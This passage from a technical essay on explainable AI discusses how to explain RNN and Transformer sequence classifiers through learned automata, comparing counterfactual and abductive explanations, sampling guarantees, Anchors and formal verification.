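| Dynamic time warping | total size of the differences after the best alignment | 1 | 98 | 0 |

Dynamic time warping allows one number to match several in a row. The repeated 2 in the last column adds nothing to the distance because both copies match the 2 in the input.

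Each distance suits different data. Last-letter distance is useful when a trader wants to know how far today's price can fall before the signal changes. Manhattan distance suits small measurement errors that affect every reading. Edit distance is better for a log with missing or duplicate entries, and time warping for events that can happen faster or slower.

Hamming and edit distance ignore the size of a change, so replacing 2 with 100 counts the same as replacing it with 2.1. A counterfactual can therefore be very close by either measure but look nothing like the input. Under time warping, a counterfactual can be at distance 0 from the input, which shows that timing affects the label but gives no margin.

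### What 600 samples guarantee

The numbers in step 3 come from Hoeffding's inequality. The user chooses a target agreement p, a tolerance γ and an error probability ε. The program then draws n = ln(1/ε) / (2γ²) samples, rounded up, and allows n(1 − p) disagreements, rounded down. Hong and colleagues set p to 0.95 and both γ and ε to 0.05, so n is ln 20 / 0.005 ≈ 599.1, which rounds up to 600, and the limit is 30 disagreements. Passing this test means at least p − γ = 90% agreement, with 95% confidence.

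This is very cautious. An automaton with exactly 90% agreement would produce 60 disagreements on average, and the chance of 30 or fewer is less than one in 20,000. An exact calculation supports a claim of about 93% agreement at the same confidence.

A second bound limits how often the automaton's label changes nearby. Suppose the program searches around every sample on which the automaton and the network agree, and finds no change in the automaton's label. Then, with 95% confidence, the two agree but the automaton labels some nearby sequence differently for at most 1 − 0.05^(1/600), or about 0.5%, of sequences. Together, the two bounds give 90% confidence that, for at least 89.5% of sequences, the automaton agrees with the network and its label stays the same nearby.

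The stability is the automaton's. Hong and colleagues point out that the network may still change its label somewhere in the same neighbourhood.

They also warn that the guarantee covers only one round. A bad automaton has another chance to pass in every round, so with up to ten rounds the general formula gives a confidence of 1 − 10 × (0.05 + 0.05) = 0, which guarantees nothing. They fix this by dividing both error probabilities by ten, which requires about 460 more samples per round. Even without this change, the agreement bound holds in practice, because the chance that a bad automaton passes is less than one in 20,000 per round and therefore less than one in 2,000 over ten rounds. The stability bound rises from 0.5% to about 0.9% over ten rounds at the same confidence.

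### Results for 190 configurations

The experiments cover 19 tasks. Seven are variants of the Tomita grammars, with the letters replaced by numbers. Eleven are patterns such as "strictly increasing", "two peaks" and "higher highs and higher lows". The last is to recognise the digit 1 from the average brightness of each row of an image. Hong and colleagues trained an LSTM and a Transformer on each task and ran the loop with all five distances, which gives 190 configurations. They limited changes to a distance of less than 1 for last-letter, Manhattan and time-warping distance, and to a single change for Hamming and edit distance.

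| Distance | Confirmed change of label | Accepted as stable | Undecided | Spurious witnesses | Cost of confirmed changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last-letter | 14 | 21 | 3 | 358 | 0.0625 |
| Hamming | 35 | 2 | 1 | 50 | 1 |
| Manhattan | 19 | 15 | 4 | 835 | 0.011 to 0.106 |
| Edit | 36 | 0 | 2 | 362 | 1 |
| Time warping | 38 | 0 | 0 | 232 | 0 to 0.083 |
| Total | 142 | 38 | 10 | 1,837 | |

The runs that reached a conclusion took a median of about three minutes and at most 28. Learning the automaton took nearly all of the time, and the search for nearby sequences took less than 3%.

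A run ends with a confirmed change as soon as one of the sampled sequences has a nearby sequence with a different label. Most of these tasks should have such a pair even when the network is correct, so the 142 confirmed changes don't show that the networks are unreliable. For example, a perfect network for "strictly increasing" must change its label when the last number of an increasing sequence is replaced with one smaller than the number before it. The confirmed sequences are still useful as explanations because they show where the network's boundary lies, but readers need to know the task to judge whether the boundary is in the right place.

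With time warping, the label could be changed for all 38 networks. In 26 cases the changed sequence was at distance zero from the input, so stretching or compressing the input was enough. These results are less alarming than they look, because repeating a number breaks "strictly increasing" and repeating a letter breaks a pattern like ababab. In 36 of the 38 cases the changed sequence differed in length from the input, so a search restricted to the original length would not have found it. The same was true of five of the 36 confirmed changes for edit distance.

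Under Hamming distance, the only two networks accepted as stable were trained on words with an odd number of a's followed by an even number of b's. This is hard to explain, because replacing any one letter of such a word makes the number of a's even, so the label should always change. The networks scored 100% on their test data, so they had probably learned the task. Perhaps hardly any of the 600 sampled words belonged to the language, in which case an automaton that rejects almost everything would pass.

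The spurious witnesses show why step 5 is necessary. The runs that reached a conclusion produced 1,837 of them, and each would have been a false explanation of the network if the program had reported it unchecked. They came from the 36 runs that needed more than one round, about 51 per run, while the other 144 runs finished in the first round. Manhattan distance produced the most, probably because it allows small changes to every number, and the changed input can fall between the automaton's boundary and the network's slightly different one.

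Of the ten undecided runs, seven still had more than 30 disagreements after the last round. The other three kept producing spurious witnesses.

The learned automata were small, with two to six states and one or two registers. In a separate test of the learner, they labelled at least 99.4% of the test sequences correctly on every task with a known rule except L5, where the automaton scored 79.0%. L5 consists of words that begin with a and have an even number of a's and an even number of b's. Both networks had learned this language perfectly, so the error came from the search. Parity is probably hard for simulated annealing because an automaton that is nearly right can score hardly better than chance. A learner that translates the problem into logical constraints found an automaton with 100% accuracy for L5.

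RALib, an active learner for register automata that works much like L*, did better on most tasks. It learned all seven Tomita-style languages and eight of the patterns exactly, each within 30 seconds, but failed on the three patterns that need two registers. In this comparison, the answers to its queries came from the true language, not from a network. Hong and colleagues excluded it from the digit task because nothing there could answer its queries. But the trained network could have answered them, and its answers are the right ones to use when the aim is to explain the network. For simple patterns, an active learner with the network as teacher seems at least worth trying before a random search.

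Longer patterns remain difficult. For strictly increasing sequences of a fixed length, learning reached its 30-minute limit once the automaton needed about 20 states, though the resulting automata were 94.7% to 98.4% accurate. Checking a sequence never took more than 11 seconds.

### Joining abductive explanations to extraction

Hong and colleagues call their results minimum-change contrastive explanations and distinguish them from abductive ones. These explanations also differ from CXps, which minimise the set of positions that change, regardless of how much each number changes. A trader who learns that 8 would have to fall to 3 knows what would end the signal, but not which of the earlier prices guarantee it.

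No published work seems to compute abductive explanations (AXps) for an automaton learned from an RNN or a Transformer. Extraction methods produce such automata, and Cuartas Granada and colleagues separately compute AXps for automata built from known patterns and mazes. Marzouk and colleagues mention extraction from neural networks as a reason to study weighted automata, but their results concern Shapley values. *Weighted Automata Extraction and Explanation of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2023) combines extraction with explanation for language tasks, but there is no sign that its explanations are abductive.

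Nothing technical prevents the combination. Suppose an RNN or a Transformer trained on "contains bb" rejects abab:

1. L* asks the network for labels and returns the three-state DFA.
2. The deletion algorithm returns the AXp {1, 3}, along with its two counterexamples, bbab and abbb.
3. The program runs the network on the other words that fit the pattern a?a?, which are aaaa, aaab and abaa, and on bbab and abbb.

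If the network rejects the first three and accepts the last two, then {1, 3} is an AXp of the network itself for words of four letters, regardless of how faithful the DFA is on other words.

Suppose the network has learned "contains bb or ends in baa". It accepts abaa, so the two a's don't guarantee rejection, and the program can return abaa to L* as a counterexample. Once L* has learned the network's actual language, which takes five states, the AXp of abab becomes {1, 3, 4}. The last b must stay fixed because replacing it with a gives abaa. This longer explanation is correct for the network, and it reveals the network's mistake, since the last letter of abab shouldn't matter.

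When words are long, the program can't run the network on every word that fits a pattern. But Khmelnitsky and colleagues check rules of this kind, such as "the network rejects every word of the form a?a?". Their loop could look for exceptions, and would make the automaton more accurate where the explanation depends on it.

The same approach should work for numbers. To test whether the values at certain positions guarantee a label, a program can forbid changes there, allow changes everywhere else without penalty, and use the search of Hong and colleagues to look for a sequence with a different label. An automaton for strictly increasing sequences rejects 1, 3, 2, 4. The AXp is positions {2, 3}, because a 3 followed by a 2 rules out an increasing sequence whatever the other numbers are. For the accepted sequence 1, 2, 3, the AXp is all three positions, since changing any one of them can break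 the order.

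## Whether an explanation of the automaton holds for the network

An explanation computed on a learned automaton can be false of the network that the automaton imitates. A counterfactual is a claim about one sequence, so it can be checked by running the network on that sequence. An abductive explanation (AXp) is harder to check because it covers every way of filling the free positions, and a single exception makes it false.

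### One wrong word in sixteen

Suppose a network agrees with the three-state automaton for "contains bb" on every word of length four except aaab, which the network accepts. The fidelity is 15/16, or 93.75%. The network and the automaton both reject abab.

The automaton's AXp for abab is {1, 3}, which means that it rejects every word of the form a?a?. The network accepts aaab, which has this form, so {1, 3} does not explain the network's decision. The network's own AXp is {1, 2, 3}. The second letter has to stay fixed because replacing it with a gives aaab, while the last letter can vary because the network rejects both abaa and abab. The counterfactual bbab does hold for the network, which also accepts it.

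The exception makes up 1/16 of all words but 1/4 of the words that fit a?a?. In general, if the automaton and the network disagree on a share d of all words, and a share p of all words fits the pattern, the explanation can fail on up to d/p of the words that fit, which here is (1/16)/(1/4) = 1/4.

Longer explanations are more exposed to the surrogate's errors because fewer words fit them. With two equally likely letters, a pattern that fixes ten letters fits one word in 1,024. A surrogate with 99.9% fidelity could therefore mislabel nearly every word that the pattern covers.

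That is the worst case. If the disagreements were spread evenly over all words, the explanation would fail on only 0.1% of the words that fit. But this seems unlikely, because networks tend to repeat mistakes. For example, the LSTM that accepted 25.net as an email address also accepted 2hs.net, and neither contains an @.

An ordinary fidelity test can easily miss such a cluster. Hong and colleagues use 600 random words, and on average fewer than one of them would fit a pattern with ten fixed letters. More often than not, the test would include no such word.

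### Confirmed but not nearest

A counterfactual that passes its check is true of the network, but it may not be the nearest one. The automaton rejects aaaa, and the nearest words it accepts, such as aabb, are two edits away. The network also accepts aabb, but it accepts aaab too, which is one edit from aaaa. Similarly, {3, 4} is a contrastive explanation (CXp) of the automaton's decision but not of the network's, because changing position 4 alone is enough to change the network's decision.

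"Nearest" is a claim about all the words that are nearer, so it has the same weakness as an abductive guarantee. The minimality of an AXp is much easier to confirm. A position is necessary if changing it, perhaps along with some free positions, can alter the label, and the deletion algorithm records a word that shows this for each position it keeps. The table summarises what one has to check on the network:

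| Explanation | Settled by one word | Requires checking many words |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | the changed word gets another label | no nearer word gets another label |
| AXp | a given kept position is necessary | every word that fits keeps the label |

For an AXp, the middle column can show that a position is necessary but not that it is unnecessary, because some other word might change the network's label even if the recorded word doesn't.

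For small distances, one can check nearness exhaustively. A word of 100 letters over four symbols has 300 variants with one replacement and 44,550 with two. So 300 queries can confirm that no single replacement changes the label, and 44,850 can rule out one or two replacements. An exhaustive check quickly becomes impractical for three or more, since there are over four million variants with exactly three. One should then report the confirmed distance as an upper bound.

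This matters most when someone uses the distance as a safety margin. In the price example, the automaton's signal ends when the last price falls from 8 to 3. If a network also changes its label at 3, the counterfactual is confirmed, but the network might already have changed its label at 6, in which case a trader who assumed a margin of 5 would be wrong.

Failed checks are common enough to make checking worthwhile, as the 1,837 spurious witnesses in the previous section show.

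### Sampling the words that fit

Running the network on every word that fits a pattern is practical only if few positions are free. Otherwise, a program can fill the free positions at random and check a sample.

The calculation is the same as for equivalence queries with random words. If none of N random words that fit the explanation changes the label, one can be 95% confident that the explanation fails on less than about 3/N of all such words (the 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded). With 300 words, the bound is 1%.

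The sample has to come from words that match the pattern, not from all words. In the running example, a random word of the form a?a? has a one-in-four chance of being aaab, so eleven draws would have about a 96% chance of showing that the explanation is false.

A failed draw also shows how to repair the explanation. The exception aaab differs from abab only in the second letter, so every AXp of the network's decision must include position 2. If an exception differs in several positions, every AXp must include at least one of them. This is the hitting-set relation from earlier, applied to the network.

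A low sampling bound can still allow many exceptions. A pattern with twenty free positions and two letters covers about a million words, so a failure rate of 0.1% allows about a thousand exceptions. An attacker who looks for them may well find one. Testing several explanations weakens the bound, as repeated rounds did for register automata. With ten candidates, the bound rises from about 3/N to 5.3/N.

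After sampling, the explanation is a set of positions that almost always keeps the label, so it is no longer an AXp in the strict sense. A well-known explanation method offers roughly this from the start.

### Anchors and the price of a guarantee

In *Anchors*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) explain a decision with a rule that lists some features of the input and is sufficient for the decision with high probability. The rule's precision is the probability that a random variation of the input keeps the label, given that the rule still applies. An anchor is a rule whose precision is at least some threshold, which they set at 95%.

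In one example, an LSTM labels the sentence "This movie is not bad" as positive, and the anchor is the pair of words "not" and "bad". To vary the sentence, the program replaces the other words with random words of the same part of speech, choosing those with similar meanings more often.

The search starts from the empty rule and adds one feature at a time, keeping the ten most promising rules at each stage. An algorithm for choosing between uncertain options determines which rules need more samples. The program can only estimate precision, so a rule must meet the threshold with a stated confidence. Among the rules that qualify, the program picks the one with the highest coverage, which is the share of random variations the rule applies to. *MAnchors* (2025) keeps this definition and speeds up the search by reusing earlier rules.

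Precision behaves less neatly than a guarantee. Take the network that accepts aaab, and let all words of length four be equally likely. For abab, these are the precisions of three sets of positions:

| Positions kept | Words that fit | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| {1, 3} | aaaa, aaab, abaa, abab | 75% |
| {1, 3, 4} | aaab, abab | 50% |
| {1, 2, 3} | abaa, abab | 100% |

Fixing the last letter as well as the two a's lowers the precision from 75% to 50%. Fixing more letters can never break a guarantee, so the deletion algorithm needs only one pass through the positions to find a minimal result. With a precision threshold, one pass does not ensure that the result is minimal.

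There are good reasons to accept this. *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (2022), which studies relaxed versions of AXps, points out that strict explanations can be too large for people to take in. Ribeiro and colleagues also tested whether sufficient conditions help people predict a model, a test that the literature on automata lacks. They showed 26 students explanations of models that classified tabular records or answered questions about a picture. The students then predicted the model's output on new inputs, or said they didn't know.

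After seeing one anchor, participants were right in 93% to 100% of the predictions they made, depending on the task. After one explanation from LIME, which gives each feature a weight, the range was 58% to 98%. They made fewer predictions with anchors, which is reasonable because a sufficient condition gives no information about inputs it doesn't cover. These results are encouraging for AXps too, but the anchors were if-then rules about familiar features, and positions in a string of letters may be harder to use.

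A precision of 95% still allows one exception in twenty. *On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models* (La Malfa, Zbrzezny and colleagues, 2021) found that an anchor often doesn't prevent small changes to the other words from changing the label. Such exceptions hardly matter to someone who wants a rough idea of why a review was classified as positive, but they do matter in a filter for malicious traffic.

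Ribeiro and colleagues also object to learned surrogates, because a simple model of the whole network can't capture all its behaviour, and users who don't know where it is faithful draw wrong conclusions. The running example supports this objection. Sampling the words that fit each explanation largely answers it, because this measures faithfulness on the words the explanation covers. But if the explanation has to pass such a test anyway, why learn an automaton first?

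One reason is that an automaton saves computation over many inputs. Once a program has the automaton, it can find candidate explanations without querying the network again, while Anchors starts a new search for each input. For a single explanation, Anchors probably takes less computation. A program can also search the automaton for rare exceptions that random draws would miss. The automaton handles insertions and deletions, while the text variations in Anchors all have the same length.

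### Words unlike the test data

A surrogate may closely match the network on the tested words and still differ from it on the words an explanation covers. Training does not teach the network to produce sensible outputs for unrealistic strings, so high fidelity on real sequences is little evidence that an abductive explanation (AXp) holds for the network, unless the explanation also covers only realistic words.

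Length causes a similar problem. If a freed position can hold a string of any length, the explanation covers arbitrarily long words, but a finite test only checks words up to some length. *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (2019) gives a theoretical reason to worry about this for Transformers. It shows that in a fixed Transformer with soft attention (the usual kind, which takes weighted averages over positions), changing a single symbol has less and less effect on the output as the input gets longer. The paper concludes that such a Transformer can't make good predictions on long inputs when the correct output depends strongly on individual symbols. In an RNN, one symbol can still have a large effect on the final state after a long input.

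A DFA's ability to distinguish words doesn't weaken with length. The automaton for "contains bb" distinguishes a million a's from the same word with two adjacent b's in the middle as sharply as it distinguishes aa from bb. A Transformer's ability may weaken, so a Transformer that agrees with the automaton on short words may disagree on long ones, as the Transformers trained on Parity did in Adriaensen and Maene's experiments.

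The theorem is about how much the network's outputs can differ, and nearly equal outputs, such as 50.1% and 49.9%, can still give different labels. So the labels could in principle remain correct at any length, but with margins so small that rounding errors might decide them. For a Transformer, it seems wise to restrict explanations to tested lengths.

### The same labels from a different mechanism

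A surrogate can agree with the network on every word and still work differently, just as Erickson's fourteen-state automaton works differently from the three-state one. This doesn't affect AXps and counterfactuals, but it means that a surrogate with three states doesn't show that the network has three states too.

Abdullah X (*Markovian Circuit Tracing*, 2026) tested claims of this kind in a setting where the right answer was known. He generated sequences from a random process with four hidden states, each of which tends to produce certain visible symbols, and trained small two-layer Transformers to predict the next symbol. He sorted the networks' activations into four clusters, matched the clusters to the hidden states, and measured how often one cluster followed another. If the networks track the hidden states, these frequencies should match the true transition probabilities.

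The table shows the error in the recovered probabilities, measured as Kullback-Leibler divergence (0 is a perfect match). In the last column, the cluster labels are in random order.

| How well symbols reveal the hidden state | Trained network | Untrained network | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well | 0.114 | 0.120 | 0.379 |
| Moderately | 0.221 | 0.271 | 0.355 |
| Barely | 0.360 | 0.350 | 0.367 |

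In the first row, untrained networks do almost as well as trained ones, so the trained networks' advantage over shuffled labels does not show that they have learned the state machine. When each symbol nearly determines the state, any network that passes its input along will produce activations that fall into the right clusters. Training makes a clear difference only in the middle row.

He also replaced the activation at one position with the average of a chosen cluster. In the first condition, using the right cluster moved the network's prediction towards the one appropriate to the hidden state, and using the wrong cluster moved it away. In the last condition, the wrong cluster worked about as well as the right one. The trained networks in all three conditions predicted the next symbol almost as well as possible, so near-perfect prediction didn't imply that a network had four distinct internal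 states.

The failure in the last condition is less surprising given that even an ideal observer would name the hidden state correctly only 38% of the time. A good predictor therefore has to track how likely each state is, and there is no reason to expect those probabilities to form four clusters. In a task like "contains bb", the word determines the automaton's state exactly, so cleaner clusters are plausible. The networks were also tiny, and the method was given the correct number of states in advance.

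The untrained network is the most useful part of the study for automata extraction. Methods that cluster or partition activations can find state-like structure that comes from the input and the architecture. Anyone claiming that a network learned an automaton's states should run the same extraction on an untrained copy and test whether changing the supposed state changes the output as the automaton predicts.

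### Explaining the network itself

An explanation computed directly on the network avoids the question of whether it transfers from an automaton. Ignatiev and colleagues computed such explanations for small networks with a fixed number of features, and La Malfa and colleagues extended the approach to text.

La Malfa and colleagues have the user assign a number to each word, then look for the set of words with the lowest total that guarantees a network's label. If all the numbers are equal, the result is a smallest explanation. A network for text turns each word into a vector, and the vector of each word outside the set may move only within a region, such as the smallest box that contains the vectors of the k most similar words. A verifier, a program that proves properties of a network from its weights, then either confirms that no combination of these changes alters the label or returns a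 counterexample.

The limit is necessary because unrestricted changes would usually make the whole text the only explanation. For a ten-word film review that calls a sequel "gorgeously elaborate", this already happens when each vector may move by a distance of only 0.1. A guarantee over the box covers all the similar words, but the box also contains many vectors that belong to no word. The explanation may therefore have to include extra words to rule out inputs that nobody could type.

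In the best case, the result is a proof about the deployed network, which sampling cannot provide. La Malfa and colleagues use such proofs to check for bias. Suppose a film's director shouldn't affect how a network rates a review. The decision is biased if some permitted change to the director's name alone alters the label, which happens exactly when every valid explanation includes the name. A surrogate is enough to prove that a decision is biased, because the proof needs only one confirmed counterfactual that changes nothing but the name. Proving that a decision is not biased requires covering every permitted change to the name.

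Their method can also repair explanations from other sources. It takes a set of words that doesn't quite guarantee the label and finds which words to add so that it does, while minimizing an objective function. They apply this to anchors, but it would work equally well for an AXp from a surrogate. In the running example, it would turn {1, 3} into {1, 2, 3}.

This approach is difficult to scale. La Malfa and colleagues worked with fully connected and convolutional networks and texts of up to 100 words, not with RNNs or Transformers. Their search often failed to finish when the permitted changes were large, until they added fast attacks that find counterexamples by changing only a few words. *VeriX* (2022) builds on their definition but computes minimal explanations rather than the smallest ones, because searching for the smallest is too slow for large networks and high-dimensional inputs.

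Verification is even harder for sequences. *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* explains the actions of a network that steers a robot over several steps. The direct approach is to unroll the network by joining one copy per step into a single network. Explaining k steps then requires verifying a network k times as large. Verification is NP-complete, so the time for each query may grow exponentially with the network's size, and finding a minimal explanation takes one query for every feature at every step.

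The paper also gives a faster method, which frees features one step at a time while all features of later steps stay fixed. If any action changes, the action at the current step must also change, so the verifier can ignore the later steps. The paper reports large savings over earlier formal methods in tests on two navigation tasks.

This shortcut doesn't work for an RNN that labels a whole sequence. The state vector carries the effect of an early change forward even when the later symbols are fixed, and the only label comes at the end, so a verifier would have to consider every step from the change onwards. For a sequence of 100 symbols, that could mean 100 queries about a network made of up to 100 copies of the RNN, whereas a DFA needs about a million simple steps in total.

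Verification has continued to improve, and Hong and colleagues list tools for RNNs and Transformers published as recently as 2026. Most of these tools need the network's weights, so they cannot be used on a model available only through an online service. Where the weights are available and the network is small, a direct proof is clearly better than a surrogate. A learned automaton could still help by suggesting counterexamples that change only a few symbols, which La Malfa and colleagues' search needed.

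### Sequences of unlimited length

Direct methods face a further obstacle when inputs can be any length. Hong and colleagues note that whether small changes can alter a label is generally undecidable for RNNs and Transformers, because these networks can be Turing-complete, meaning they can carry out any computation.

Suppose an RNN simulates a computer program, advancing the simulation with each letter it reads, and accepts a word if the program has stopped by the end of the word. If freed positions can hold any string, the empty set of positions is an AXp for a rejected word exactly when the RNN rejects all words, which means that the program never stops. A procedure that checked AXps for every such network would therefore solve the halting problem, which Turing proved no procedure can do.

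Like the earlier result on the equivalence of RNNs and DFAs, this one assumes unlimited precision, which the RNN needs to store the program's memory. *On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures* (2019) proves that an abstract Transformer with residual connections is also Turing complete. That proof also assumes unlimited precision, and it lets the Transformer generate as many intermediate outputs as the program needs. It therefore doesn't directly apply to a classifier that gives its label after a single pass, without intermediate outputs.

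With a finite alphabet and a fixed length, there are finitely many words to try, so AXps under the one-symbol rule are always decidable. The practical obstacle is the number of words. Stating a maximum length avoids undecidability, so undecidability is hardly a reason to give up on direct explanations.

Nor is it an argument for surrogates, since the difficulty only moves from the explanation to the equivalence query, which is undecidable too.

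### Putting the automaton in charge

If the automaton makes the decisions, its explanations don't have to hold for a network. Each AXp provably holds for the classifier in use, the nearest counterfactual is exact, and computing either takes a fraction of a second. Shvo and colleagues train DFAs to use as classifiers, with some loss of accuracy on long sequences. Another option is to train a network, extract an automaton from it, and use the automaton instead.

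High fidelity is an argument for replacing the network with its surrogate. If a surrogate is good enough to explain the network's decisions, it is hard to argue that it isn't good enough to make them. On the distribution used to measure fidelity, the accuracies of the surrogate and the network can differ by at most the share of inputs on which they disagree. In Hong and colleagues' experiments, the accepted register automata agreed with their networks on a median of 99.6% of the validation sequences, so replacing the network would change measured accuracy by at most 0.4 percentage points in the median case, and might improve it.

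Deploying the automaton in place of the network isn't always an option. An outside auditor has to explain the network that a company uses. The few inputs on which the automaton and the network disagree may also include the ones that matter most, such as rare attacks in a log of ordinary traffic. And for many tasks there is no accurate automaton to deploy. Ribeiro and colleagues observe that almost no interpretable rule-based system suits text or images, and automata learners have not yet produced an accurate automaton for ordinary language. In those tasks, though, an automaton would also be a poor basis for explaining the network.
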